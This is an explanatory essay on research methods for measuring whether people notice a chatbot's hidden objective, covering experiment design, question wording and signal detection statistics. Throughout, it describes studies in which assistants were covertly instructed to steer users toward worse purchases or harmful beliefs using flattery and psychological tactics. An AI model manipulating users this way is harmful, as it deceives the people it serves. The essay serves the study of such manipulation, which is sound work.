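# Measuring Whether People Detect a Language Model's Hidden Objective

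## What counts as detecting a hidden objective

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bases its replies partly on instructions that the user never sees. A company can use those instructions to set a tone or keep the assistant on topic, but also to favour a sponsor's product, a worse option or one side of a political question. A *hidden objective* is a goal that the model pursues in a conversation without disclosing it to the user, and *covert steering* means moving the user's choice or belief towards that goal. Several research groups have given a model a hidden objective, let people talk to it, and tried to measure whether their choices or beliefs changed and whether they noticed. Noticing is hard to measure because people can notice different things.

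### Four levels of detection

Suppose Nora wants a fitness tracker. She tells a shop's chat assistant her budget, says she walks to work and wants to monitor her heart rate, and asks which of four models to buy. The shop has instructed the assistant to push one of them, a band with a low price and a monthly subscription. The assistant is friendly and asks about her walks. It describes the subscription band warmly and at length, and calls the model that fits her budget "fine for basic needs". When Nora asks about the monthly fee, it says the fee comes to less than a coffee a week. She buys the band.

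Nora might come away feeling that something was off, because the coffee remark was an odd answer to a question about cost and the praise went on a bit. This is the weakest kind of detection. Chatbots ramble and make mistakes for ordinary reasons, so she may well blame a glitch. She may even recognise a particular tactic and still miss the objective. For example, she could notice the flattery and conclude only that somebody designed the chatbot to be nice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) classify emotional and social tactics separately from the hidden incentive.

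Or she might decide that the assistant had an aim of its own and was trying to steer her toward it. (Here "aim" means what the instructions direct the model to do, whether or not a model can want things.) People can reach this conclusion without working out anything more specific. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed people who had just talked to a manipulative assistant, and one of them described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The remark describes this state well, but it isn't evidence of what people notice unaided, because that interviewee had on-screen labels flagging the manipulative messages.

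Identifying the assistant's aim is a further step beyond detecting that it had one. If Nora reasons that shops like to sell expensive things, she may guess that the assistant was pushing the most expensive of the four trackers. She would be right that it had an aim but wrong about what it was. She could also name the band, or the interest behind it (the shop wants monthly income), and a researcher has to decide whether either counts as a full answer.

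Finally, Nora might detect that the assistant changed her choice. Whether it did depends on what she would have bought otherwise. She might recognize the sales pitch and still insist, perhaps correctly, that she would have picked the band anyway. Researchers can show that steering changed a group's choices by comparing that group with one that nobody steered. For any single person they can only guess, because they can't observe what that person would have chosen with an honest assistant. Researchers can therefore mark Nora's answer to "which tracker was it pushing?" right or wrong, but they usually can't do the same for "did it change your mind?"

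People don't always reach these levels in order. Nora could realise at home that she had wanted a cheap tracker and ended up with a subscription, but have no idea how it happened. The most useful practical division is between *noticing*, which means reporting that the assistant was biased, was pushing something or had an aim of its own, and *identification*, which means correctly naming what it was pushing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses this division in its questions. Participants first report whether they perceived any bias, and only those who did then pick out the products they think the system favoured.

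People often confuse these four things with a fifth, which is detecting that the other party is an AI. Nora knows she is talking to software, but she can't infer from this whose interests the software serves. A human sales assistant on commission could have steered her in the same way. A notice reading "you are chatting with an AI" therefore wouldn't help her detect the hidden objective, and it might even lower her guard if she thinks of computers as impartial. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect a similar effect when people take financial advice from a chatbot. Their participants knew from the start that they were dealing with an AI, so whatever they failed to detect was something else.

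### The standard experiment

The trial by Sabour and colleagues has nearly every part of the usual design. In one scenario, about buying a fitness tracker, participants read a ready-made request from an imaginary buyer, with a budget and a list of needs, and saw four unbranded trackers in random order. One suited the buyer. The others were a suspiciously cheap pre-order model with few or no reviews, a model that had too many features and cost too much, and a model with a low starting price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four trackers, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the trackers again.

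Participants are randomly assigned to a version of the assistant because people differ in ways that could affect the results, such as how wary they are. If participants chose their own version, a difference between groups might reflect the people rather than the steering.

The versions differ in the *system prompt*, the instructions that the assistant's operator places before the conversation and that the user does not see. In the steered versions of Sabour and colleagues' trial, the researchers chose one of the bad options as the target and assigned the model 100 points for getting the user to choose it, 50 for any other bad option, and none for the good one. One steered version also gave the model a list of psychological tactics it could use. Everything else, including the underlying model and the screen, stayed the same. A careful study then checks that the model followed its prompt, as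 Shen and colleagues did by having people read a sample of the conversations. This matters for detection because a model sometimes fails to follow its instructions, and a participant who reports nothing wrong in that case is correct.

One group, the *neutral arm*, talks to an assistant with no hidden objective ("arm" is the usual word for a group in a trial). It gives researchers two baselines: how much people change their minds after an ordinary chat about fitness trackers, and how many people will call any chatbot biased. Without the second baseline, it is hard to say whether complaints about a steering assistant reflect anything people noticed about it.

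A truly neutral assistant is hard to arrange for comparison. Sabour and colleagues concede that their neutral assistant, which was instructed to act for the user's benefit, may still have carried biases from the underlying model. The comparison groups in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment used either a search engine or a chatbot that described books in neutral language, but both listed sponsored books first, so a shopper who reported bias had some basis for it. Smith and colleagues had no neutral group. Both of their groups talked to the same manipulative assistant, and one also saw warnings about it. That is the right comparison for testing warnings, but it cannot show how often people suspect an assistant that has no hidden objective.

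The next measure is the outcome that the steering was supposed to change, which is a choice in some studies and a belief in others. In the shopping experiment, participants picked an e-book that they expected to receive from a catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average and quality would not explain a preference for them. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar instead, which roughly tested how much they valued it. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs by having people rate a statement on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The *belief shift* is the second rating minus the first. For example, someone who had asked the assistant whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

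The researchers ask about the assistant only after participants have made their choice. A question about bias hints that there might be some, so participants who heard it before choosing would no longer be the unsuspecting users the study set out to observe. For the same reason, the researchers have to ask their questions before anyone explains the experiment. Smith and colleagues, for instance, ask participants an open question about what they think the assistant was trying to achieve, then reveal the answer.

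The reveal is the *debriefing*, when researchers tell participants what the study was about. Ethics boards expect it because these studies deceive people. Shen and colleagues describe their study as involving authorised deception. Participants agreed to the procedure without knowing about the hidden incentive, and learned at the end that it existed and what it was. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had consented in general to studies involving deception. This is ethically sensible, but it may have made the sample a little more alert to tricks than ordinary shoppers are.

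After debriefing, researchers can no longer measure whether participants notice the hidden objective, because they have all been told about it, but researchers can study how knowing affects them. Salvi and colleagues offered participants the choice between the book and the dollar again after the debriefing. Smith and colleagues debriefed participants in two steps. They first disclosed the assistant's incentive and asked participants to judge its advice again, then explained the whole study.

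The advantage of this setup is that the researchers chose the hidden objective, so they can tell whether Nora's guess is right. Outside the laboratory, a user who suspects a chatbot of favouring a brand usually has no way to check, and neither does anyone studying that user.

### Why researchers measure detection apart from influence

One reason is that most of these authors include covertness in their definition of manipulation. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Shen and colleagues, who draw on the philosophers Robert Noggle and Daniel Susser, list hiddenness first among the marks of manipulation, meaning that the system works towards an undisclosed goal that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. On this view, persuasion means arguing openly for a position that the listener can weigh on its merits.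 Sabour and colleagues make much the same distinction.

However, these definitions use "hidden" in two senses. An objective can be hidden because nobody disclosed it, or because the person didn't notice it. The researcher ensures the first by writing the system prompt and not telling participants what it says. The researcher can establish the second only by asking participants or watching what they do. If Nora worked out halfway through that the shop wanted to sell her a subscription, the objective was still undisclosed, but what happened to her was closer to an ordinary hard sell.

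Google DeepMind (2026) puts less emphasis on covertness. It describes harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, and gives the example of a model that uses fear to press someone into a bad decision about their health. A person could feel that pressure clearly and still give in to it. The word "trick" implies some concealment, but on this definition the harm matters more than whether anyone noticed the method. A participant could also detect a hidden objective that posed no threat, because some of the hidden incentives that Shen and colleagues gave their assistant were prosocial, meant to promote the user's wellbeing.

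The other reason to measure detection separately is practical, because much thinking about consumer protection treats users' own vigilance as a safeguard. Salvi and colleagues call mandatory disclosure the natural policy response to AI salesmanship, on the premise that consumers who know a system is promoting certain products should be able to protect themselves. That premise holds only if people recognise the promotion and change what they do as a result. Measuring influence alone tests neither condition. Nora might see through the pitch and buy the band because it suits her, or miss the pitch entirely and buy another tracker because she hates subscriptions. If few customers buy the band, they may have been vigilant, or the assistant may have been unpersuasive.

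### Persuasion knowledge

The idea that recognition should change how people respond goes back to research on advertising. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. They proposed a model of how people develop this persuasion knowledge and use it to judge both the product and the marketer. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, similarly describe persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish with them.

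The part of Friestad and Wright's model that matters most for hidden objectives is the change-of-meaning principle. When a person comes to see a feature of a message as a persuasion tactic, the feature takes on a new meaning. "Less than a coffee a week" is a helpful comparison if Nora thinks she is getting advice. Once she takes it for a sales technique, she treats it as information about the shop, and may wonder why the shop wanted the fee to seem smaller. In the model, people cope with persuasion in pursuit of their own goals, so Nora can recognise the pitch and still decide that the band is worth having. A study that finds people noticing the tactic and buying anyway therefore does not refute the model.

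Friestad and Wright had in mind advertisements and salespeople, whose motives are seldom in doubt. A car buyer assumes that the dealer wants a profitable sale, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice may make no such assumption. Nora could know about upselling and subscriptions and still not use that knowledge, because nothing indicated that she was being sold something. People can therefore miss covert steering because they lack persuasion knowledge, in which case teaching them the tactics would help, or because nothing in the conversation prompted them to use it, in which case a cue about the assistant's motive would help.

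Timing also matters, because recognizing the assistant's aim can affect Nora's purchase only if it happens before she pays. In the standard experiment, participants fill in a questionnaire after making their choice, and some probably work out the assistant's aim only then, as they look back over the conversation. Researchers count them as having noticed, even though they noticed too late to protect their choice.

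## The questions researchers ask to find out whether people noticed

Questionnaire results about whether people noticed a hidden objective depend heavily on wording. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 250 people talked to a manipulative assistant without any warnings and then rated it on seven-point scales. On average they gave 5.0 to the statement that it had good intentions and 4.3 to the statement that its advice was biased. A researcher who had asked only about intentions would have reported that the group was fairly trusting, while one who had asked only about bias would have reported that it was divided.

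### Unprompted remarks

The least suggestive method is to ask for general feedback and see whether anyone brings up manipulation. Sabour and colleagues ended their trial with two open questions, one about whether the assistant had been helpful and one about participants' overall impressions. They counted the people whose overall impressions mentioned a perceived attempt at manipulation, such as a feeling that the assistant had an ulterior motive. No question had suggested this idea, so such a remark is good evidence that the person noticed something. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of people who talked to one steering assistant made such a remark, as did 29% of those who talked to the other and nobody in the neutral arm.

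The other participants' comments are harder to interpret. Nora might have found the coffee comparison suspicious and still written "quick and friendly" because that was her overall impression. A count of unprompted remarks is therefore a minimum for how many people noticed. The true number could be a good deal higher, especially since this study took about an hour and few people feel like writing much at the end of one that long. Participants also had three conversations before they gave feedback, so a remark about ulterior motives doesn't show which conversation prompted it.

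Coders then have to decide which answers count as a mention of steering. A participant who writes "It kept coming back to the cheap one" could be accusing the assistant of steering or complaining about repetition. Coders who know that the participant talked to a steering assistant may be quicker to read the answer as an accusation, so it is safer to hide that from them and to have two people code the answers independently.

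Free-text answers are also much less useful once a researcher has raised the subject. Salvi and colleagues invited shoppers to suggest improvements and add comments only after asking them about bias, so a complaint about steering would not have been spontaneous.

### Asking what the assistant was trying to do

Researchers can also ask a more pointed open question about the assistant's aim. Smith and colleagues asked "what do you think the AI assistant was trying to achieve" and required an answer of at least 20 characters. The answer can show that a participant noticed a hidden objective ("it was trying to sell me something") or identified it ("it wanted me on the subscription band"). Participants have no list to choose from, so they are unlikely to give a specific, correct answer by luck.

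Many answers are ambiguous. If Nora writes "help me choose a tracker", she may have suspected nothing, or she may have thought the question was about the assistant's official job. If she writes "get me to buy the band", she might be complaining about a sales pitch or describing a recommendation she was grateful for. A follow-up question about why the assistant favoured the band would help distinguish these meanings.

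The researcher also needs to know the right answer, which is easy when the hidden objective concerns fitness trackers and harder when it concerns beliefs. Smith and colleagues instructed their assistant to move people towards a harmful view of the topic each person had chosen. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. They also gave the assistant five kinds of hidden incentive and told it not to use the same one in consecutive replies. A participant could therefore correctly describe what the assistant was doing halfway through the conversation but miss its overall direction.

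### Suspicion ratings

Ratings are quicker to answer than open questions, and they can pick up a mild suspicion that a person wouldn't bother to write down. Smith and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the advice was "biased: it pushed me toward one particular conclusion or course of action". This measures only whether people noticed a bias, since someone can agree strongly without knowing the assistant's objective.

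The statement also combines pushing with bias, though an honest adviser pushes people towards one conclusion when one option is clearly best. If the assistant had told Nora three times to buy the tracker that fitted her budget, she could have agreed that it pushed her but denied that it was biased. This is one reason a suspicion rating means little without a neutral arm. Averages can also hide disagreement, since a mean of 4 could come from a group in which everyone was unsure or from one in which half were certain of bias and half saw none.

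*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a broader rating. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative techniques in 10 of its 28 replies. Afterwards they rated how present "dark patterns" had been, from "very absent" to "very present". Dark patterns are design tricks that steer users against their own interests, and the term is much more familiar to researchers than to the public. Two of the five groups read a briefing on it before they started. The control group did not, so someone in it who felt that the chatbot was favouring a hotel may not have connected that with the term.

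The techniques in this experiment also included flattery and claims of human experience, which a chatbot can use without a hidden objective. A participant could give a high rating because the chatbot claimed to remember the smell of bread, without ever suspecting that it was favouring a hotel.

Consumer researchers already have a scale for something close to suspicion. Campbell (1995), in *When Attention-Getting Advertising Tactics Elicit Consumer Inferences of Manipulative Intent*, measured whether people who see an advertisement conclude that the advertiser is trying to persuade them by unfair or inappropriate means. Respondents rate statements about whether the advertisement is fair and whether its way of persuading is acceptable. The scale can show whether people object to a sales pitch, but it doesn't separate noticing the pitch from disapproving of it. A shopper who spots the pitch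 at once but considers it normal for shops might get a low score.

Campbell's scale also presupposes an advertiser. People watching a television commercial already know there is one, but a chatbot user who reads a statement about "the advertiser" learns that there may be one.

### Yes or no, and then which one

Salvi and colleagues asked their shoppers, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and a second question: "Which of these books did the AI shopping assistant seem to be biased towards?"

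Answers depend heavily on what shoppers understand by "bias". Someone who thinks the assistant oversold a thriller may put that down to enthusiasm and answer no. Someone else may answer yes because it recommended only bestsellers. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", yet this group's average score for naming promoted books was only 35%. Some of these shoppers probably overlooked the labels. Others may have reasoned that an openly labelled promotion isn't bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that shoppers may not have considered the labels when judging whether the model was biased. Asking whether the assistant had promoted some books more than others would have avoided part of the problem.

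The yes/no question also misses partial knowledge. A shopper who has a faint suspicion but answers no never sees the list, even if she could have picked out the right book.

In a *forced choice*, researchers ask everyone the second question, and each person must pick one of several fixed answers. Nora would have to say which of the four trackers the assistant had favoured, with no option for "don't know". Or she might have to choose among possible aims, such as finding her the best fit, selling her a subscription, collecting data about her health and keeping her chatting. People differ in how sure they need to be before they accuse anyone, and a forced choice largely removes that difference from the results. Guessing also has a known success rate, which is one in four here if the options are equally tempting.

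People who didn't notice the steering seldom guess evenly among the options. Nora might pick the subscription band because subscriptions have annoyed her before, or because she bought it and assumes any steering worked. Researchers can deal with the first problem by randomizing which tracker the assistant pushes, so that a dislike of subscriptions leads to the right answer no more often than chance. The second problem is harder to remove, because people who bought the tracker it pushed will be right if they just name what they bought.

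Another drawback of forced choice is that recognising an aim on a list is much easier than thinking of it. If Nora picks the right answer, she has shown that she can work out the aim when someone tells her to look for one, but she may not have thought of it while she was shopping.

### Flags and accusations during the conversation

Researchers can also collect evidence during the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues put a small flag icon on the chatbot's messages and let participants click it whenever they thought a message contained a dark pattern. At one point the chatbot warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, and participants then chose between the two. Because each flag has a definite time, a flag on that description would show that a participant was suspicious before choosing, though not what they suspected. A later questionnaire can't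 establish that timing.

80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, but it is unclear how much of this was failure to notice. Flagging was extra work that didn't help participants plan a trip, and they may have been unsure what qualified. In two groups, a monitoring tool already raised alerts about suspicious replies, so participants had little reason to flag those replies themselves. On the other hand, seeing an icon for flagging messages could make people more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary chatbot, since they might infer that some messages deserve flagging.

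People most often flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed to have human feelings or memories, at 14%, compared with 4% for flattery. I can only guess why, but these claims may have stood out because they are strange coming from software, whether or not it is steering anyone.

Researchers can also search the transcripts for accusations. This requires no question and so can't plant a suspicion, but it can miss users who suspect the assistant without saying so. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from the participants who were shown on-screen warnings. Some asked the assistant whether it was manipulating them, and one complained that it was steering them towards a single option. But only 4.6% of messages challenged its motives, although a notice after its third reply had told everyone in this group that it could be manipulative. People argued with the substance of what it said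 about six times as often.

### Trust and helpfulness

Many studies also measure how much people trusted the assistant. Smith and colleagues used the statement "I trust this conversational partner had good intentions", from the study by Shen and colleagues. They also asked participants to rate how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the assistant was. These are the four dimensions of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, which Malle and Ullman (2021) set out in *A Multidimensional Conception and Measure of Human-Robot Trust*. Smith and colleagues used one adjective for each dimension, while the full measure has several.

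Reliability and capability concern performance, while sincerity and ethics concern character. The difference matters because an assistant with a hidden objective can be very good at its job. Nora could rate the shop's assistant as highly capable because she noticed how smoothly it handled her question about the fee. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, on-screen warnings lowered ratings of ethics more than ratings of capability, as one would expect if people had started to doubt the assistant's motives.

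The ratings of character are indirect evidence of noticing, and ratings of helpfulness are weaker evidence because a person can suspect an aim and still find the advice useful. Among people in the study by Sabour and colleagues who discussed purchases with the assistant that had a list of psychological tactics, 78.9% called it helpful and 28.9% mentioned signs of manipulation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 7.8% did both. Sabour and colleagues interpret the high helpfulness figures as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. That may be true of most of them, but a rating of "helpful" can't establish that any one person was unaware.

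The opposite mistake is to treat distrust as detection. Someone may rate a harmless assistant poorly because it made a factual error, or because they dislike AI in general. Researchers can allow for general attitudes by asking about them before the conversation, as Smith and colleagues did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked about trust in AI only afterwards, and found that more trusting people tended to report less awareness of dark patterns (a correlation of −0.33, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Trusting people may look less closely, or some participants may have noticed the manipulation and trusted AI less as a result. Researchers can't separate these explanations if they measure trust only afterwards.

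### When the question creates the suspicion

If a researcher asks Nora whether the assistant was biased, she may think back to the coffee comparison and sincerely report a suspicion she didn't have until she was asked.

Martin Orne (1962), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, used the term *demand characteristics* for the cues participants use to work out what an experiment is about and what the researchers expect to find. Orne argued that many participants want to be good subjects and help the study succeed. Nichols and Maner (2008) tested this in *The Good-Subject Effect* by having an accomplice tell participants the supposed hypothesis, and the participants then tended to behave in ways that confirmed it. Similarly, a participant who guesses that researchers hope to expose a manipulative chatbot might report more suspicion than she felt.

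These cues can come before the conversation starts. Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers beforehand whether they worried that "AI systems may influence my decisions more than I realize". Smith and colleagues asked whether AI assistants are generally honest about what they are trying to do. Such questions measure prior attitudes, but they may make people wary. For this reason, Poonsiriwong and colleagues left their trust questions until the end, but that made the correlation ambiguous. No order avoids both problems unless researchers ask about attitudes in a separate survey some days earlier.

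A cover story can help hide a study's purpose. Sabour and colleagues presented their trial as a study of personalised decision-making with AI, and worded the instructions to avoid demand characteristics. Researchers can also hide a revealing question among ordinary ones. When Salvi and colleagues recruited e-book readers, they mixed the question about e-books with others about podcasts, video calls and fitness apps. A question about bias would stand out less among questions about speed, tone and ease of use.

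For the questions after the conversation, the standard remedy is to go from vague to specific. Bargh and Chartrand (2000), in *The Mind in the Middle*, recommended this procedure, called *funnel debriefing*, for experiments on priming. In those experiments researchers expose people to words or images that may influence what they do next, and need to know whether anyone saw the connection. Despite its name, the funnel comes before the researchers explain anything. For Nora it might go like this:

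1. How did the conversation go?
2. What do you think the assistant was trying to do?
3. Did it seem to favour any of the trackers?
4. Which one did it favour most? (Please guess if you aren't sure.)
5. When did you first think so?
6. What do you think this study was about?

The researcher saves each answer before showing the next question and doesn't let Nora change it. If she mentions the subscription band at question 2, she needed very little help. If she first mentions it at question 4, she could work it out when pressed, which is a weaker result.

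The question about the study comes last because it prompts Nora to think like a participant in an experiment. People who take part in many online studies know that researchers sometimes deceive them. She might guess "manipulative AI" merely because she is in a study with a chatbot, then look back over the conversation for evidence. This doesn't matter much if she has already answered the questions about the assistant.

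A funnel doesn't remove suggestion entirely. Question 2 already implies that the assistant had an aim, and a long series of questions makes it fairly obvious that the researchers are looking for something. Researchers could measure this effect by starting a random half of the participants at question 3 and comparing their answers to that question with the other half's.

The existing studies follow this order only in part. Salvi and colleagues asked about general satisfaction, then bias, then particular books, which is roughly a funnel. Smith and colleagues asked for the bias rating before the open question about the assistant's aim. Participants therefore read a statement that the advice pushed them towards one conclusion just before they described that aim in their own words. Their answers may show more suspicion than they would otherwise have volunteered, and the study could have swapped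 the two questions without any drawback.

Both groups of researchers asked about bias before debriefing participants. The timing matters because when Smith and colleagues repeated the bias rating after revealing the hidden incentive, the average among people who had seen no warnings rose by about one point.

### Silence and hindsight

Even carefully ordered questions can't make people report everything they noticed. Some don't think it's worth mentioning that a shop's assistant pushed the shop's products, because that seems normal to them. Others may be embarrassed, because admitting they saw through the pitch means admitting they bought the product anyway. If answering yes leads to more questions, experienced respondents may also have learned to answer no to finish sooner.

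Orne described another reason participants may not admit what they noticed, which he called a "pact of ignorance". Participants sense that they shouldn't have seen through the experiment and that their data may be useless if they say so. Researchers don't want to throw data away, so neither side raises the subject. In online studies, participants may also worry about losing paid work. Smith and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people do studies for pay, and accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 90%. Someone who depends on such ratings for future work might well keep quiet about having spotted the trick. Researchers can reduce this worry by telling participants, before they ask, that no answer will affect payment or approval.

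People can also wrongly claim that they knew all along, partly because few of us like to look gullible. Their memory can also mislead them. Once Nora knows that the shop was pushing the subscription, the coffee comparison looks like an obvious sales line, and she struggles to recall how innocent it seemed. She may honestly believe that she noticed at the time.

In interviews that Smith and colleagues held while developing their warnings, several people said that the labels on manipulative messages matched what they had already sensed. They may have been right, because this early version of the assistant was often so blatant that people recognised its intent by themselves, and the researchers later made it subtler. But such claims are hard to judge, because nobody asked the interviewees what they had sensed until after they had seen the labels, which may have influenced their answers.

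The interviewers scrolled back through the transcript with each person, picked out a message from before the first warning, and asked whether it read differently now than it had at the time. This was a sensible approach, since the question makes it easy to admit to having missed something. But it still relies on memory, and an answer recorded before the first label appeared would have been better evidence.

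## How answers become a detection rate

Suppose researchers repeat Nora's fitness-tracker experiment with a few hundred people, ask them afterwards whether the assistant was biased, and find that 30% of those who talked to the steering assistant say yes. It is tempting to report that 30% of people noticed. But if 30% of the neutral arm also says yes, the steering had no effect on the answers. If nobody in the neutral arm says yes, the same 30% is good evidence that people picked up on something. (The tracker results here and below are invented.)

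Memory researchers face the same problem. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes a person who studies 25 faces, is shown the same 25 again, and says she has seen every one before. She may have an excellent memory, or she may remember nothing and say yes to everything. Only a test that includes new faces can distinguish the two, and Wixted calls leaving them out a surprisingly common mistake. A neutral arm serves the same purpose here as the new faces.

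### Separating sensitivity from readiness to say yes

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of steered people who say they were steered. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of people in the neutral arm who say they were steered. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone, and later applied it to medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury decisions.

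Applied to steering, the theory assumes that every conversation leaves a person with some amount of suspicion. Steered conversations leave more on average, but some leave less than honest ones do, because a steering assistant can be subtle and an honest one can praise a tracker clumsily. A person says yes if her suspicion exceeds a threshold called the *criterion*. If a leading question lowers the criterion, both H and F rise, though people are no better at telling the two assistants apart.

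To measure how well people tell them apart, researchers convert each percentage with a function called z. Picture the suspicion levels in one arm as a bell curve, with the criterion somewhere along it. From the share of people above the criterion, z works out how far the middle of the curve lies above it, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). If 50% say yes, the criterion is exactly in the middle and z is 0. If 84% say yes, z is about 1, and if 16% do, it is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

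- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves. It is 0 if people can't tell the assistants apart. The second formula gives c, the criterion's distance from the point halfway between the curves. c is positive when people are reluctant to say yes and negative when they say it readily.

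Suppose the neutral arm's figure in the tracker experiment is 20%. Then z(H) is −0.52 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is about 0.32. Now suppose the researchers repeat the experiment with a more leading question, such as "In what ways did the assistant try to push you towards a product, if any?" This time 60% of steered people report a push, but so do 48% of the neutral arm.

| | Plain question | Leading question |
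|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 30% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 20% | 48% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Criterion, c | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| Difference, H − F | 10 points | 12 points |
| Ratio, H/F | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| "Corrected for guessing", (H − F)/(1 − F) | 12.5% | 23% |

The headline detection rate doubles, but people discriminate no better than before, as measured by d′. Among the other measures, the difference rises slightly, the ratio falls, and the rate corrected for guessing nearly doubles.

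Wixted explains that every measure of accuracy implies a theory of what goes on in people's heads. The correction for guessing assumes that a person either detects the steering or detects nothing and says yes at random. If that were true, the leading question would really have helped nearly twice as many people. Signal detection theory assumes that suspicion comes in degrees, which seems more plausible for something like Nora's unease about the coffee comparison. The ratio isn't neutral either. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, argue that it mixes people's ability to discriminate with their readiness to say yes.

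The distinction matters when something appears to improve detection. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also produces more false memories. Hypnosis may improve memory, or hypnotised people may simply report things they are less sure of because they think the researcher wants them to. Similarly, a warning about manipulative chatbots could make people better at detecting a hidden objective, or just more willing to report one.

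Studies of training show how to check whether people have become better at discriminating or just more inclined to give one answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the small change in their criterion could have been chance. The evidence on games and videos that teach people about misinformation tactics has been less settled. An early reanalysis of a few experiments concluded that the games mainly made people more inclined to call any news false, including true news. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that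 discrimination did improve. The larger analysis is the better guide, but the original experiments could not have settled the question without recording how people judged true news.

Sensitivity can also be high when the detection rate is low. A gap of ten percentage points corresponds to a d′ of 0.32 when the rates are 30% and 20%, but to about 1.1 when they are 11% and 1%. Because unprompted complaints are rare in both arms, a study that counts them may report a lower detection rate than a study that asks a direct question, yet show that people discriminate better.

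When nobody in the neutral arm complains, as happened in the purchase scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, z(F) is minus infinity and d′ has no usable value. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of yes answers in each arm and 1 to the number of people. The result depends heavily on the size of the study. With a hit rate of 30% and no false alarms, d′ is about 1.7 if each arm has 40 people and 2.5 if each has 400. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the model Claude Fable 5 spotted every fake portrait, with a d′ of 5.50 before this correction and 3.41 after it. A study with an empty cell should also report the raw counts.

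### When each person answers only once

In Wixted's example of a proper memory test, one person judges 50 faces, half of them new, so a researcher can calculate that person's d′. Nora talks to one assistant and answers once, so she contributes to either the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, and only the group has a d′. Eyewitness research has the same limitation. *A perceptual scaling approach to eyewitness identification* explains that each witness sees either a line-up that contains the culprit or one that doesn't. Researchers can still calculate d′ for the group. In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, witnesses who saw a single suspect identified 85.6% of guilty suspects and 6.4% of innocent ones, for a d′ of 2.58, so 0.32 is very poor by comparison.

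Groups that respond very differently can have the same d′. In one group, everyone who talked to the steering assistant might have felt slightly more suspicious than they otherwise would have. In another, one person in eight might have fully recognized the steering, while the rest noticed nothing and 20% of them said yes, as they would about any chatbot. Both groups would have a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The difference matters for consumer protection because some people in the second group could have defended themselves.

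The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both arms. Steering that alarms a few people and leaves the others untouched would break this assumption. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ then varies with the criterion, and that researchers can't detect the problem from yes/no answers.

People also differ in how much suspicion they need before they say yes. When each person answers only once, this variation makes the group look less sensitive than its members. Suppose each person would have a d′ of 1 if tested many times. If people's criteria vary as much as the suspicion a given person feels from one conversation to the next, the group's d′ is only about 0.7. Morey and colleagues (2008) show that pooling answers across people or test items distorts estimates of d′ however much data there is, so adding participants won't fix this. They recommend models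 that estimate the variation between people, but these need several answers from each person.

Ratings are a partial remedy. If participants rate their suspicion from 1 to 7, researchers can count a rating of 7 as a yes, then 6 or above, then 5 or above, and so on, which gives six pairs of hit and false-alarm rates instead of one. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, whose shape helps show whether the assumptions behind d′ hold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen steered person gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the neutral arm, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that the ratings don't separate the two arms. Researchers who already collect suspicion ratings and have a neutral arm could report this area without collecting more data.

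### Correcting forced choices for lucky guesses

A forced choice removes the criterion, because everyone has to pick something. Suppose the researchers make each steered participant say which of the four trackers the assistant favoured, and 40% pick the right one. Guessing alone would get 25%. The usual correction, where p is the proportion correct and k the number of options, is

(p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

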